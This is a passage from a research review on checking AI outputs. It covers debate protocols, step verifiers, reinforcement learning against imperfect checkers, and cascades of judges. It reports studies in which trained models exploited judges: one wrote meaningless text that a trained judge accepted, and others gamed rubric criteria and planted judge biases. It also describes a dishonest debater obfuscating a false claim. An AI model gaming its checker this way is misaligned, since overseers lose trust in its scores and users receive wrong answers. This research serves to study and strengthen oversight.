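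People also disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a protocol in which each judgement is a probability. In its main example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find one study flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters examine that study, and the first model wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

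The number of judgements in this protocol grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small change in the judgements can affect the final answer. For a fixed K, the number does not grow with the length of the argument. For K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the saving disappears well before K gets that large.

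### Errors that neither side can find

When an argument is too long to write out, the models can debate it recursively. The first model splits its claim into a few smaller claims, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and the first model splits that one again. The judge sees only the last, smallest claim. The main objection, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, is that a dishonest model can split a false claim so that nobody can tell which part is wrong.

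Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. A dishonest model claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both models know that at least one of these claims is false. Finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

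The honest opponent has to guess which claim is false, which turns the debate back into a random spot check. If each split produces ten claims and only one is false, the opponent has a one in a million chance of following the error through six splits. Obfuscation also emerged in earlier debate experiments. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring the whole argument in writing, so the opponent can inspect every step.

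The 2025 paper proposes prover-estimator debate. The first model, the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The opponent, now the estimator, states how likely each part and each combination of parts is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a question that a human can judge. The prover earns a reward for showing that the estimates are wrong.

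In the prime number example, suppose there are ten ranges and one contains a factor. The estimator can output that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with a 10% chance for each. This already refutes the conclusion that the number is prime. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it can't pick one where the estimate is far off. It will probably pick a true claim that the estimator rated 90% likely to be true, and earn very little.

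This puts an honest prover at a disadvantage, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of changing. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them support it has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all 200 of its parts to be true has ρ = 200.

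The proof promises different things to the two sides:

- An honest prover wins if it can answer every question that comes up and the argument is stable.
- An honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward down even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

If every way of splitting a correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument, raising a false alarm rather than risking a false acceptance.

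The guarantee may require a lot of computation in practice. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. The estimator must keep its error below that margin, and its work grows with the inverse square of the margin, a factor of about 17 million here. The work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and later joined as co-authors. The revised version is dated July 2026.

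### When the checker has to learn what an error is

Checking the step that contains the error helps only if the judge can recognise it. An LLM judge has learned to recognise errors from examples, so its mistakes depend on what it has learned. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) work out which guarantees are possible for such a judge.

They describe learning as a process of elimination. The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with a human expert. It receives chains of reasoning one at a time, and for each it either names the first bad step or accepts the whole chain. The expert then gives the correct verdict, and the learner discards every candidate that disagrees with it.

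If the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Starting from a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes, however many chains it sees, but some of these may be false acceptances. A learner that must never accept a bad step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. All of its mistakes are then false alarms, and each may eliminate only one candidate.

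Balcan and colleagues also cover the cases in between, where the learner may make a fixed number of false acceptances over its lifetime. For a million candidates, their general bound gives these limits:

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing even one false acceptance can therefore prevent a huge number of false alarms. The limits are for the worst case, and some sets of candidates are much easier to learn. One set requires the maximum number of mistakes when no false acceptance is allowed, but only one mistake in total when one false acceptance is allowed.

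These limits hold for any sequence of chains, including one from a writer that adapts to the verifier's answers. An earlier paper, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), instead assumes that the problems come from a fixed source. It covers verifiers that never accept faulty reasoning, but training them requires a reference solver to supply correct solutions to each practice problem. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

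A good step verifier can also make a weak model much more reliable. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps without an error about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model tries again after every rejection, it needs about 40 single-step attempts on average to finish all 20. With an imperfect verifier, false acceptances determine how often the finished reasoning is wrong, while false alarms mainly make the system give up more often, which is a reason to weight them differently.

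The theory's main assumption is that training could produce a model that always agrees with the expert, which is hard to confirm for an LLM judge. The learner also needs either an expert to mark the first bad step in the chains it learns from or all the correct solutions to each practice problem. If nobody labels the work the judge checks after training, it gets no feedback on its later mistakes, and the elimination stops. Unless the expert also marks steps that lead nowhere, even a perfect verifier would accept a chain of valid steps that never answers the question.

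## What happens when a model is trained against the checker?

Developers also use checkers to train language models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces it.

### What selection does to near misses

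In this invented example, a model's answers are 30% correct, 20% near misses that the checker always accepts, and 50% gross errors that it always rejects. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to how many of that kind the checker accepted.

One round of training removes the gross errors, leaving only the kinds of answers that the checker accepts. These made up 50% of the original answers (30% correct and 20% near misses), so the new mix is 60% correct and 40% near misses. The checker now accepts every answer, so further rounds change nothing. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 100%, but true accuracy has risen only from 30% to 60%. The false acceptance rate has risen from 29% (20 of 70 wrong answers) to 100% because the checker, which hasn't changed, now receives no errors except near misses.

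Suppose instead that the checker rejects each near miss half the time, at random, and still accepts every correct answer.

| After round | Near misses never rejected: correct | Near misses never rejected: near misses | Near misses rejected half the time: correct | Near misses rejected half the time: near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 86% | 14% |
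| 3 | 60% | 40% | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 98% | 2% |

Each round halves the ratio of near misses to correct answers, so near misses fall to 2% after 5 rounds. If the checker caught only one near miss in ten, this would take 33 rounds, and if it caught none, near misses would stay at 40%.

An average detection rate can hide this difference. Suppose near misses come in two equally common kinds, and the checker always rejects one and never rejects the other. It rejects half of all near misses, so the first round still ends at 75% correct and 25% near misses. But the remaining near misses are all of the undetected kind, so later rounds don't change the mix.

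Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for a common training method that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. In their equations, the direction of learning depends on the checker's recall minus its false alarm rate. Wrong answers die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the mix of right and wrong answers stays the same. Halving the difference roughly doubles the training time but does not change the final result. In the illustration with undetected near misses, the difference starts at 71 percentage points and falls to zero after one round, so a checker's recall before training can predict the outcome poorly.

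### Planting near misses in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. A program can always compute the right answer to these problems. With a faultless checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then introduced various faults into the checker.

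One faulty checker accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with a faultless checker. Random checker mistakes, at rates of 20% or 50%, mostly just slowed learning.

In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered its initial false acceptance rate. Yet the models ended up less accurate than with the full range, probably because the reward pushed all their answers in one direction. The simple selection model does not predict this because it treats the kinds of answer as fixed.

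Other faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy stalled at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with the faultless checker. The second word usually came with a method that produced wrong answers, so rewarding the word also rewarded the method. A fault that took effect only half the time did not spread, as the selection model would suggest.

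Egashira and colleagues also tried using the faultless checker for some of the training steps. Where accuracy had stalled, using it for one step in ten repaired most of the damage. Where accuracy had collapsed, one step in ten was too few, but one in two prevented the collapse. An occasional deep check can therefore help training a lot, although few real tasks have a faultless checker.

### A more accurate checker that trained worse

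For mathematics problems with short answers, developers usually use a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers because those were written in an unexpected form. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, and the share reached 22% on the hardest set of problems.

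To reduce the false alarms, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that the program rejected. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version of the checker.

| Checker that supplied the reward | Best average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Program alone | 55.0% |
| Program, then a language model | 57.3% |
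| Program, then the same language model after training as a checker | 55.6% |

The specially trained judge was the more accurate of the two on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while the model's accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model had learned to write meaningless text that the judge accepted. No person would have called these answers near misses. Training can find any answer that the checker accepts, even one that doesn't resemble correct work. Some Lean provers may have found the `apply?` bug in the same way.

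A different judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no such gap between reward and accuracy. The untrained judge showed no gap either, though it was easy to fool in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find the untrained judge's faults.

False alarms matter more for some kinds of problems than others. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of them to answers that contain ordinary language. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that choosing a program or a language model as the checker mattered little when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a lot when they were complex mathematical objects.

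Checking smaller units does not remove the danger if the check still relies on a model's judgement. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which the reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The accuracy of the model being trained fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school problems. In another experiment with a step scorer, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so much of the gain had come from wording.

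### Rewards from detailed rubrics

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no short reference answer. For each question, developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have an LLM judge decide which criteria the answer meets. The unit of checking is then a single criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

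| Judge and subject | Wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The false acceptance rates are higher than the figures in the middle column because they count only the criteria an answer failed to meet.

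The rise under the weak judge may be partly because the model ran out of real improvements to make. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The wrong credits are familiar near misses. A language model sorted 53,447 of them by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unsaid, such as a required qualifier. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the three causes had nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during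 training.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged long answers with more false claims, but they did not test this by changing the rubrics. The panel also consists of language models, which may miss the same problems as the judges.

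Two newer methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. This cannot help with an error that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

A model trained against a judge does not exploit every weakness in it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an LLM judge to see which ones a model would exploit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. A stronger model might have exploited those as well.

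### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Training may also make the remaining errors harder for a reader to notice. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (April 2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues examined whether the explanations that models give with their answers help people or other models tell right answers from wrong ones. Three LLM judges read each answer with its explanation and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers divided the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the explanation. The verifiability score is the judges' accuracy averaged over the four groups, and guessing scores 0.5.

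Zhu and colleagues followed two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, from their initial training through three later stages. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while verifiability hardly changed and sometimes fell. The falls came mainly from wrong answers. For example, the judges accepted some wrong answers to grade-school problems when they saw no explanation. Reading the explanation led them to reject 71.7% of these answers at one stage of training, but only 60.2% after the next stage, which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

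Larger models showed a similar pattern. Among seven models tested on five benchmarks, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, again mainly because of their wrong answers. Explanations did not help people much. In a test with 40 mathematics problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

Adding information to the explanations improved verifiability, but rewording them or making them sound less certain did not reliably help. For mathematics, the useful information came from a model that compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, it came from a stronger model that checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

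These results do not isolate the effect of training against a checker, because the later stages combine several methods. Stronger models also tend to fail only on harder questions, where errors are harder for anyone to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced this second problem by comparing models only on questions that every model sometimes got wrong. Each of the fifteen models checked answers from all fifteen without seeing the reference answers.

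Errors from stronger models were harder to catch. On mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models' answers often contained contradictions, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A better checker helped little with these consistent errors. GPT-4o improved the strong models' results hardly more than a 7-billion-parameter checker did.

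Suppose that half of the weak model's answers and a fifth of the strong model's are wrong, and that the checker accepts every correct answer. At the rejection rates above, checking would reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to 24% for the weak model, but only from 20% to 17% for the strong one. The strong model would still be more accurate, but checking would help it much less. Today's models are far better than these at both writing and checking answers, so the exact rates will have changed.

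### Noisy rewards that still train well

An imperfect checker can still be good enough for training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. At each step, they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at a random share of the problems. The model's score on separate problems, measured with correct test results, was 0.890 when no training results were reversed. The score stayed within 1 point of that when results were reversed for up to 20% of the problems, but was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40% and above. The experiment was small, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

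The explanation is similar to that for the selection model with random detection. When all the results for a problem are reversed, training pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction. If this happens 30% of the time, the average push is still in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength (70% minus 30%).

This tolerance depends on the kind of noise. Plesner and colleagues chose again which results to reverse each time a problem came up, so the checker had no lasting blind spots. Reversing the results of individual attempts, instead of whole groups, lowered the best score by about 4 points at a noise rate of only 10%. The best score was 0.900 with real test results, 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the results, and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did.

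A rise in scores is also weak evidence that the checker is good. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may be less general than the number of studies suggests.

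Even errors that a checker consistently misses do not always become more common during training. In another study covered by the review, the tests for some Python problems accepted programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of these programs were wrong. Training on the weaker tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, although the selection model would have predicted growth. The gaps in the tests probably differed too much between problems for the model to learn a general way of exploiting them.

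## How should the depth be set for a given job?

A deeper check uses more resources and may reject more correct work. Whether it is worth using depends on how often errors occur and how much harm each missed error does.

### A stopping rule

Suppose an operator could replace the current check with one a level deeper, such as the same reviewer at higher effort. The deeper check adds Δc to the cost per output, Δr to recall and Δf to the false alarm rate. An escaped error costs L, and a false alarm costs A.

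An output is wrong with probability w, the base rate. The deeper check then has an extra chance Δr of catching it and saving L, so it saves w·Δr·L per output on average. With probability 1 − w the output is correct, and the deeper check has an extra chance Δf of rejecting it at a cost of A. The operator pays Δc in both cases. Going a level deeper is therefore worthwhile while

w·Δr·L > Δc + (1 − w)·Δf·A

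L should include only the harm that nothing later would prevent. If a person will later read the work and catch half of the remaining errors, L is halved. L also varies between outputs, since a bug in payment code does more harm than one in a help page. An operator can work out the break-even value of L once and compare each job's L with it.

### Break-even prices for a code reviewer

The other terms come from Shen and colleagues' experiment on 90 Django patches. Moving Opus from low to medium effort adds $0.0505 to the cost of each review and raises recall by 20 percentage points, with no extra false alarms. At a base rate of 16.7%, the higher recall yields 0.167 × 0.20, or about 0.033, extra catches per review. The change is therefore worthwhile if an escaped error costs more than $0.0505 / 0.033, or about $1.50. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

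| Change | Added cost per review | Added recall (points) | Added false alarms (points) | Worth it if an escaped error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review to Opus, low | $0.044 | 33 | 6 | $0.81 + 0.87 × A |
| Opus, low to medium | $0.051 | 20 | 0 | $1.51 |
| Opus, medium to high | $0.026 | 2 | 0 | $8.43 |
| Haiku, low to medium | $0.0014 | 15 | 14 | $0.06 + 4.9 × A |
| Haiku, low to high | $0.0055 | 27 | 6 | $0.12 + 1.05 × A |

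The two Opus prices are higher than the experiment's $0.41 and $2.30 per extra catch because most patches in the experiment were wrong, and each extra catch costs more as errors become rarer. At a base rate of 2%, the two prices would be about $13 and $70.

Shen and colleagues recommend medium effort as the default for Opus. High effort breaks even when an escaped bug costs $8.43, far less than an hour of an engineer's time, so it looks worthwhile for any code in which an escaped bug would take an hour to fix. However, the evidence that high effort catches more than medium is thin. High effort caught two wrong patches that medium missed, and missed one that medium caught. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 10.8. With a 10.8-point gain, the break-even price drops to $1.42, and with a 6.5-point loss, high effort is not worth buying.

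Applying the rule one step at a time can stop an operator too early. Suppose that a false alarm costs $10 and an escaped error $30. Moving Haiku from low to medium effort pays only if an escaped error costs more than $49, so the operator would stay at low. Yet moving straight from low to high pays from about $11, because Haiku raised fewer false alarms at high effort than at medium. It is safer to compare the total expected cost of every setting:

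cost per output = c + w·a·L + (1 − w)·f·A

Here c is the price of the check, a its false acceptance rate and f its false alarm rate. With the same prices, the total cost is $4.40, $4.86 and $3.51 for Haiku at low, medium and high effort, and $2.87 for Opus at high effort. With no review, it would be $5.01. The fee for the Opus review is 12 cents of its total, and errors account for the rest.

False alarms matter most when the current check already catches nearly everything. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when asked only for a verdict, and 0.8% when also asked to explain and fix the bug. If 10 in every 100 programs are buggy, the longer review catches one more bug in 5,000 submissions. It also rejects between 2.0 and 4.9 more correct programs in every 100, depending on how borderline cases are labelled, so each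 extra bug caught brings at least 100 extra false alarms. Developers might still prefer the longer review, because they can run the proposed fix against the tests.

### Does a finer check always judge better?

Measuring Δr and Δf takes labelled examples, so a formula that predicts the best depth would be useful. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, propose one, called GRACE. A model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a verifier picks one. The parameter g sets how often the verifier checks, from once per solution (g = 0) to after every step (g = 1). Each solution costs a fixed amount to write and c₀ + c₁·g to check, so a budget of C pays for

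N = C / (writing cost + c₀ + c₁·g)

solutions. More frequent checks leave money for fewer attempts. GRACE assumes that they also make the verifier more accurate, and it derives a threshold from this trade-off. Below a certain budget the operator should mostly check whole solutions, and above it mostly steps. Variable Granularity Search varied the same frequency by experiment.

GRACE's own results on easy problems do not fit the assumption that the only drawback of step checks is fewer attempts. With 4 attempts per problem, checking whole solutions gave 88.3% correct answers and checking steps gave 85.7%. Whole-solution checking still led with 32 attempts, 89.7% to 87.4%, although Krasniqi and colleagues write that step checking wins at the high budget on both easy and hard problems. Under the assumption, a budget eight times as large should have closed more of the gap. On hard problems, step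 checks led by 2.6 points at the low budget and 7.7 at the high one. The two verifiers were also different models, so the size of the unit checked may not explain either result.

The derivation also has faults. The formula for success counts a problem as solved whenever at least one attempt is correct, even if the verifier picks a wrong one. The variable called "difficulty" is the chance that a single attempt is correct, so a high value means an easy problem. Under that definition, the theorem puts the threshold lower for easy problems, but Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that it is lower for hard ones. GRACE is therefore a poor basis for setting depth, although its practical version, which estimates each problem's difficulty and adjusts g, scored 78.5% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 76.1% for the best fixed method.

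More effort can also lower accuracy. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judges with up to 14 billion parameters, which compared solutions with a reference answer. The judges gave their verdicts either within 10 tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could do both, 8 were more accurate with short verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with reasoning on general questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on one set of commonsense puzzles.

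The scoring may explain part of the mathematics result. Labels depended only on the final answer, and the prompt for short verdicts instructed the judge to check only that answer. A judge that reasoned at length and rejected a right answer because of a wrong step would have been marked wrong. Whether or not the scoring contributed, an operator can't assume that Δr is positive.

### Spending a limited number of verifier calls

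Sometimes the operator can afford only so many calls to an expensive verifier and has to choose where to use them. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, trained a system to make this choice while a model solves mathematics problems. At each point, the model proposes several possible next steps, and the system handles them in three stages:

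1. Fixed rules discard any step that doesn't parse, uses an undefined symbol or contradicts a known condition.
2. A score ranks the remaining steps. It combines an estimate of the distance to the goal with the output of a small network that learned from earlier verdicts which steps the verifier tends to accept.
3. The verifier checks only the steps at the top of the ranking. The number depends on how widely the scores vary, within a fixed minimum and maximum.

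On the MATH benchmark, this method was more accurate than best-of-N, majority voting and beam search, and it used 44% fewer verifier calls. It is unclear how much the third stage contributed. Qu argues that the verifier should check more steps when many have similar scores, but the published formula assigns more calls when the scores are far apart.

The saving would not carry over to an operator who certifies finished work. Qu's system never uses a step that the verifier hasn't checked, so skipping a step can't let an error through, but a finished pull request that the operator skips is merged unchecked. The ranking was also trained on the verifier's verdicts, so it will tend to favour any wrong steps that the verifier accepts.

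An operator can also save calls without skipping anything, by matching the check to the kind of step. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a solution into a structured form. A program then runs every calculation and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones. An LLM judge examines only the inferences that no program can test. Before any of this, a model that sees only the question lists the question's conditions. If it could also see the solution, it might leave out a condition that the solution breaks.

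### A cheap check first

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute examines every output, and a deeper check examines those where the first has low confidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a cascade of three language models, with 8, 70 and 120 billion parameters. The operator sets a target for how often the verdicts must agree with human ones. At a target of 70%, the cascade gave a verdict on 93% of cases, and the smallest model handled more than half. At higher targets, more cases went to the larger models and more received no verdict.

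The deeper level can also use more information instead of a larger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure of a factual answer searches the web and judges again with the evidence it finds. If it is still unsure, the case goes to a person.

Cascades can save a lot of money. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On nine sets of human-labelled material, three low-priced LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev. On seven of the nine, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. But the cascades improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight.

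### Errors the cheap check is sure about

A cascade sends an error deeper only if the cheap check has doubts about it. It may accept a near miss with full confidence.

Even when such an error reaches a second judge, that judge may repeat it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on seven of the sets with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. Human raters had also disagreed about most of these items, so some of them may be matters of opinion rather than errors.

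In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the errors that remain under different rules for going deeper. They changed a number in each of 300 true statements. Three small models judged the original and altered versions from memory, by majority vote. The deeper check used the same three models but gave them a trusted source.

| Claims that get the deeper check | False claims accepted | False claims accepted that had passed unanimously | True claims accepted | Deeper verdicts used |
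|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 20.1% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| A random half | 21.2% | 10.0% | 79.2% | 454 |
| Every accepted claim | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Every claim | 0% | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Sending only the disputed claims for a deeper check can't catch a false claim that all three judges accept. Sending a random half of the claims instead, for about the same price, left nearly the same number of errors overall but only half as many that all three judges had accepted. When the altered detail was a name instead of a number, the judges were wrong together less often, and sending the disputed claims left fewer errors than choosing claims at random (3.5% compared with 7.4%).

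Using the deeper checker only on claims the cheap panel had accepted removed all the false acceptances for half the price of checking every claim. It did nothing for the 42% of true claims that the panel had rejected, so it suits an operator who worries more about false acceptances than false alarms. Because this method can only overturn acceptances, it can't add false ones. Replacing every verdict with the deeper checker's raised false acceptances from 1.3% to 13.8% on claims that contradict themselves, since comparing a claim with a source doesn't necessarily expose a fault in the claim's own logic.

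The zeros are a best case, because the source directly contradicted each altered number. When the claims were scientific and the checker had a simple search tool instead of a trusted source, checking every accepted claim cut false acceptances from 21% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%.

The stopping rule gives the same limits on lookup cost that Zhou and Lin calculate. Half of their claims were false. At that rate, when the errors are altered numbers, looking up the source of an accepted claim is worthwhile if the lookup costs less than 0.42 times the harm of accepting a false claim. If only 5% of claims were false, the limit would be about 0.04 times that harm, because nearly all the lookups would go to true claims.

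### Sending a random share deeper

A cascade can let many errors through even when its estimated error rate is low. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a cascade in which a small model answered school mathematics problems and a verifier either accepted each answer or passed the problem to a stronger model. Repeatedly retraining the small model on the stronger model's corrections made it worse. Throughout, the verifier, which did not see the correct answers, estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong. The researchers, who had the correct answers, found that the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

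The same verifier also accepted a larger share of wrong answers as the answering model improved, from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. On harder problems, a stronger verifier cut false acceptances from 42% to 5%, but it passed 46% of the problems to the expensive model. Rajput and colleagues conclude that this cancels the saving. However, even a perfect verifier would have passed on the 39% of problems that were answered wrongly. Only about 9% of the problems were passed on despite having a correct answer.

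One remedy is to send a random share of the confident acceptances to a deeper check. This catches few errors directly, because a 5% sample contains only about 5% of the near misses. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking a random 40% of items and training on the errors found lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%. Using four verifiers with unrelated blind spots lowered it to 14%, but required four times as much verification.

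A random sample is useful mainly for estimating how many confident acceptances are wrong. If the operator can't tell these acceptances apart, the stopping rule gives the same answer for all of them, so either all or none are worth checking more deeply, and the operator needs the error rate to decide which. Suppose a cascade confidently accepts 2,000 outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. Checking 100 a day at random would find about two of the 40 errors, but after a month the operator would have found about 60, enough for a useful estimate of the rate. If the deeper check misses the same errors as the shallower one, that estimate will be too low.

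When outputs differ in a known way, the operator should use that difference to set the depth. For example, a change to payment code can go straight to the deeper check, regardless of the shallower check's confidence, because the change's L is above the break-even value.

### More effort or a second checker?

An operator who can afford more checking can raise the same model's effort or add a different model. In the Django experiment, Opus rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches at medium effort and 30 at high effort. Pairing medium-effort Opus with high-effort Haiku, and rejecting any patch that either model rejected, would have brought the total to 34, for less than a third of the added cost of raising Opus to high effort. Repeating the same Opus review would probably have added little, since none of 20 repeated reviews at high effort changed its verdict.

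Adding Haiku as a second model helped much less than you would expect from its own catch rate. Haiku caught 27 of the 55 wrong patches, so if its mistakes were unrelated to those of Opus, it should have caught about 13 of the 26 that Opus missed, but it caught only five. Shen and colleagues found that differences between patches explained far more of the variation in catches than differences in model and effort.

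A second model also adds two to four false alarms among the 35 correct patches. At a base rate of 16.7%, adding Haiku is better than raising Opus's effort only if an escaped error is at least four to eight times as harmful as a false alarm. These ratios are based on a handful of patches, so another sample could change them considerably.

Adding still more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make mistakes with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

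effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

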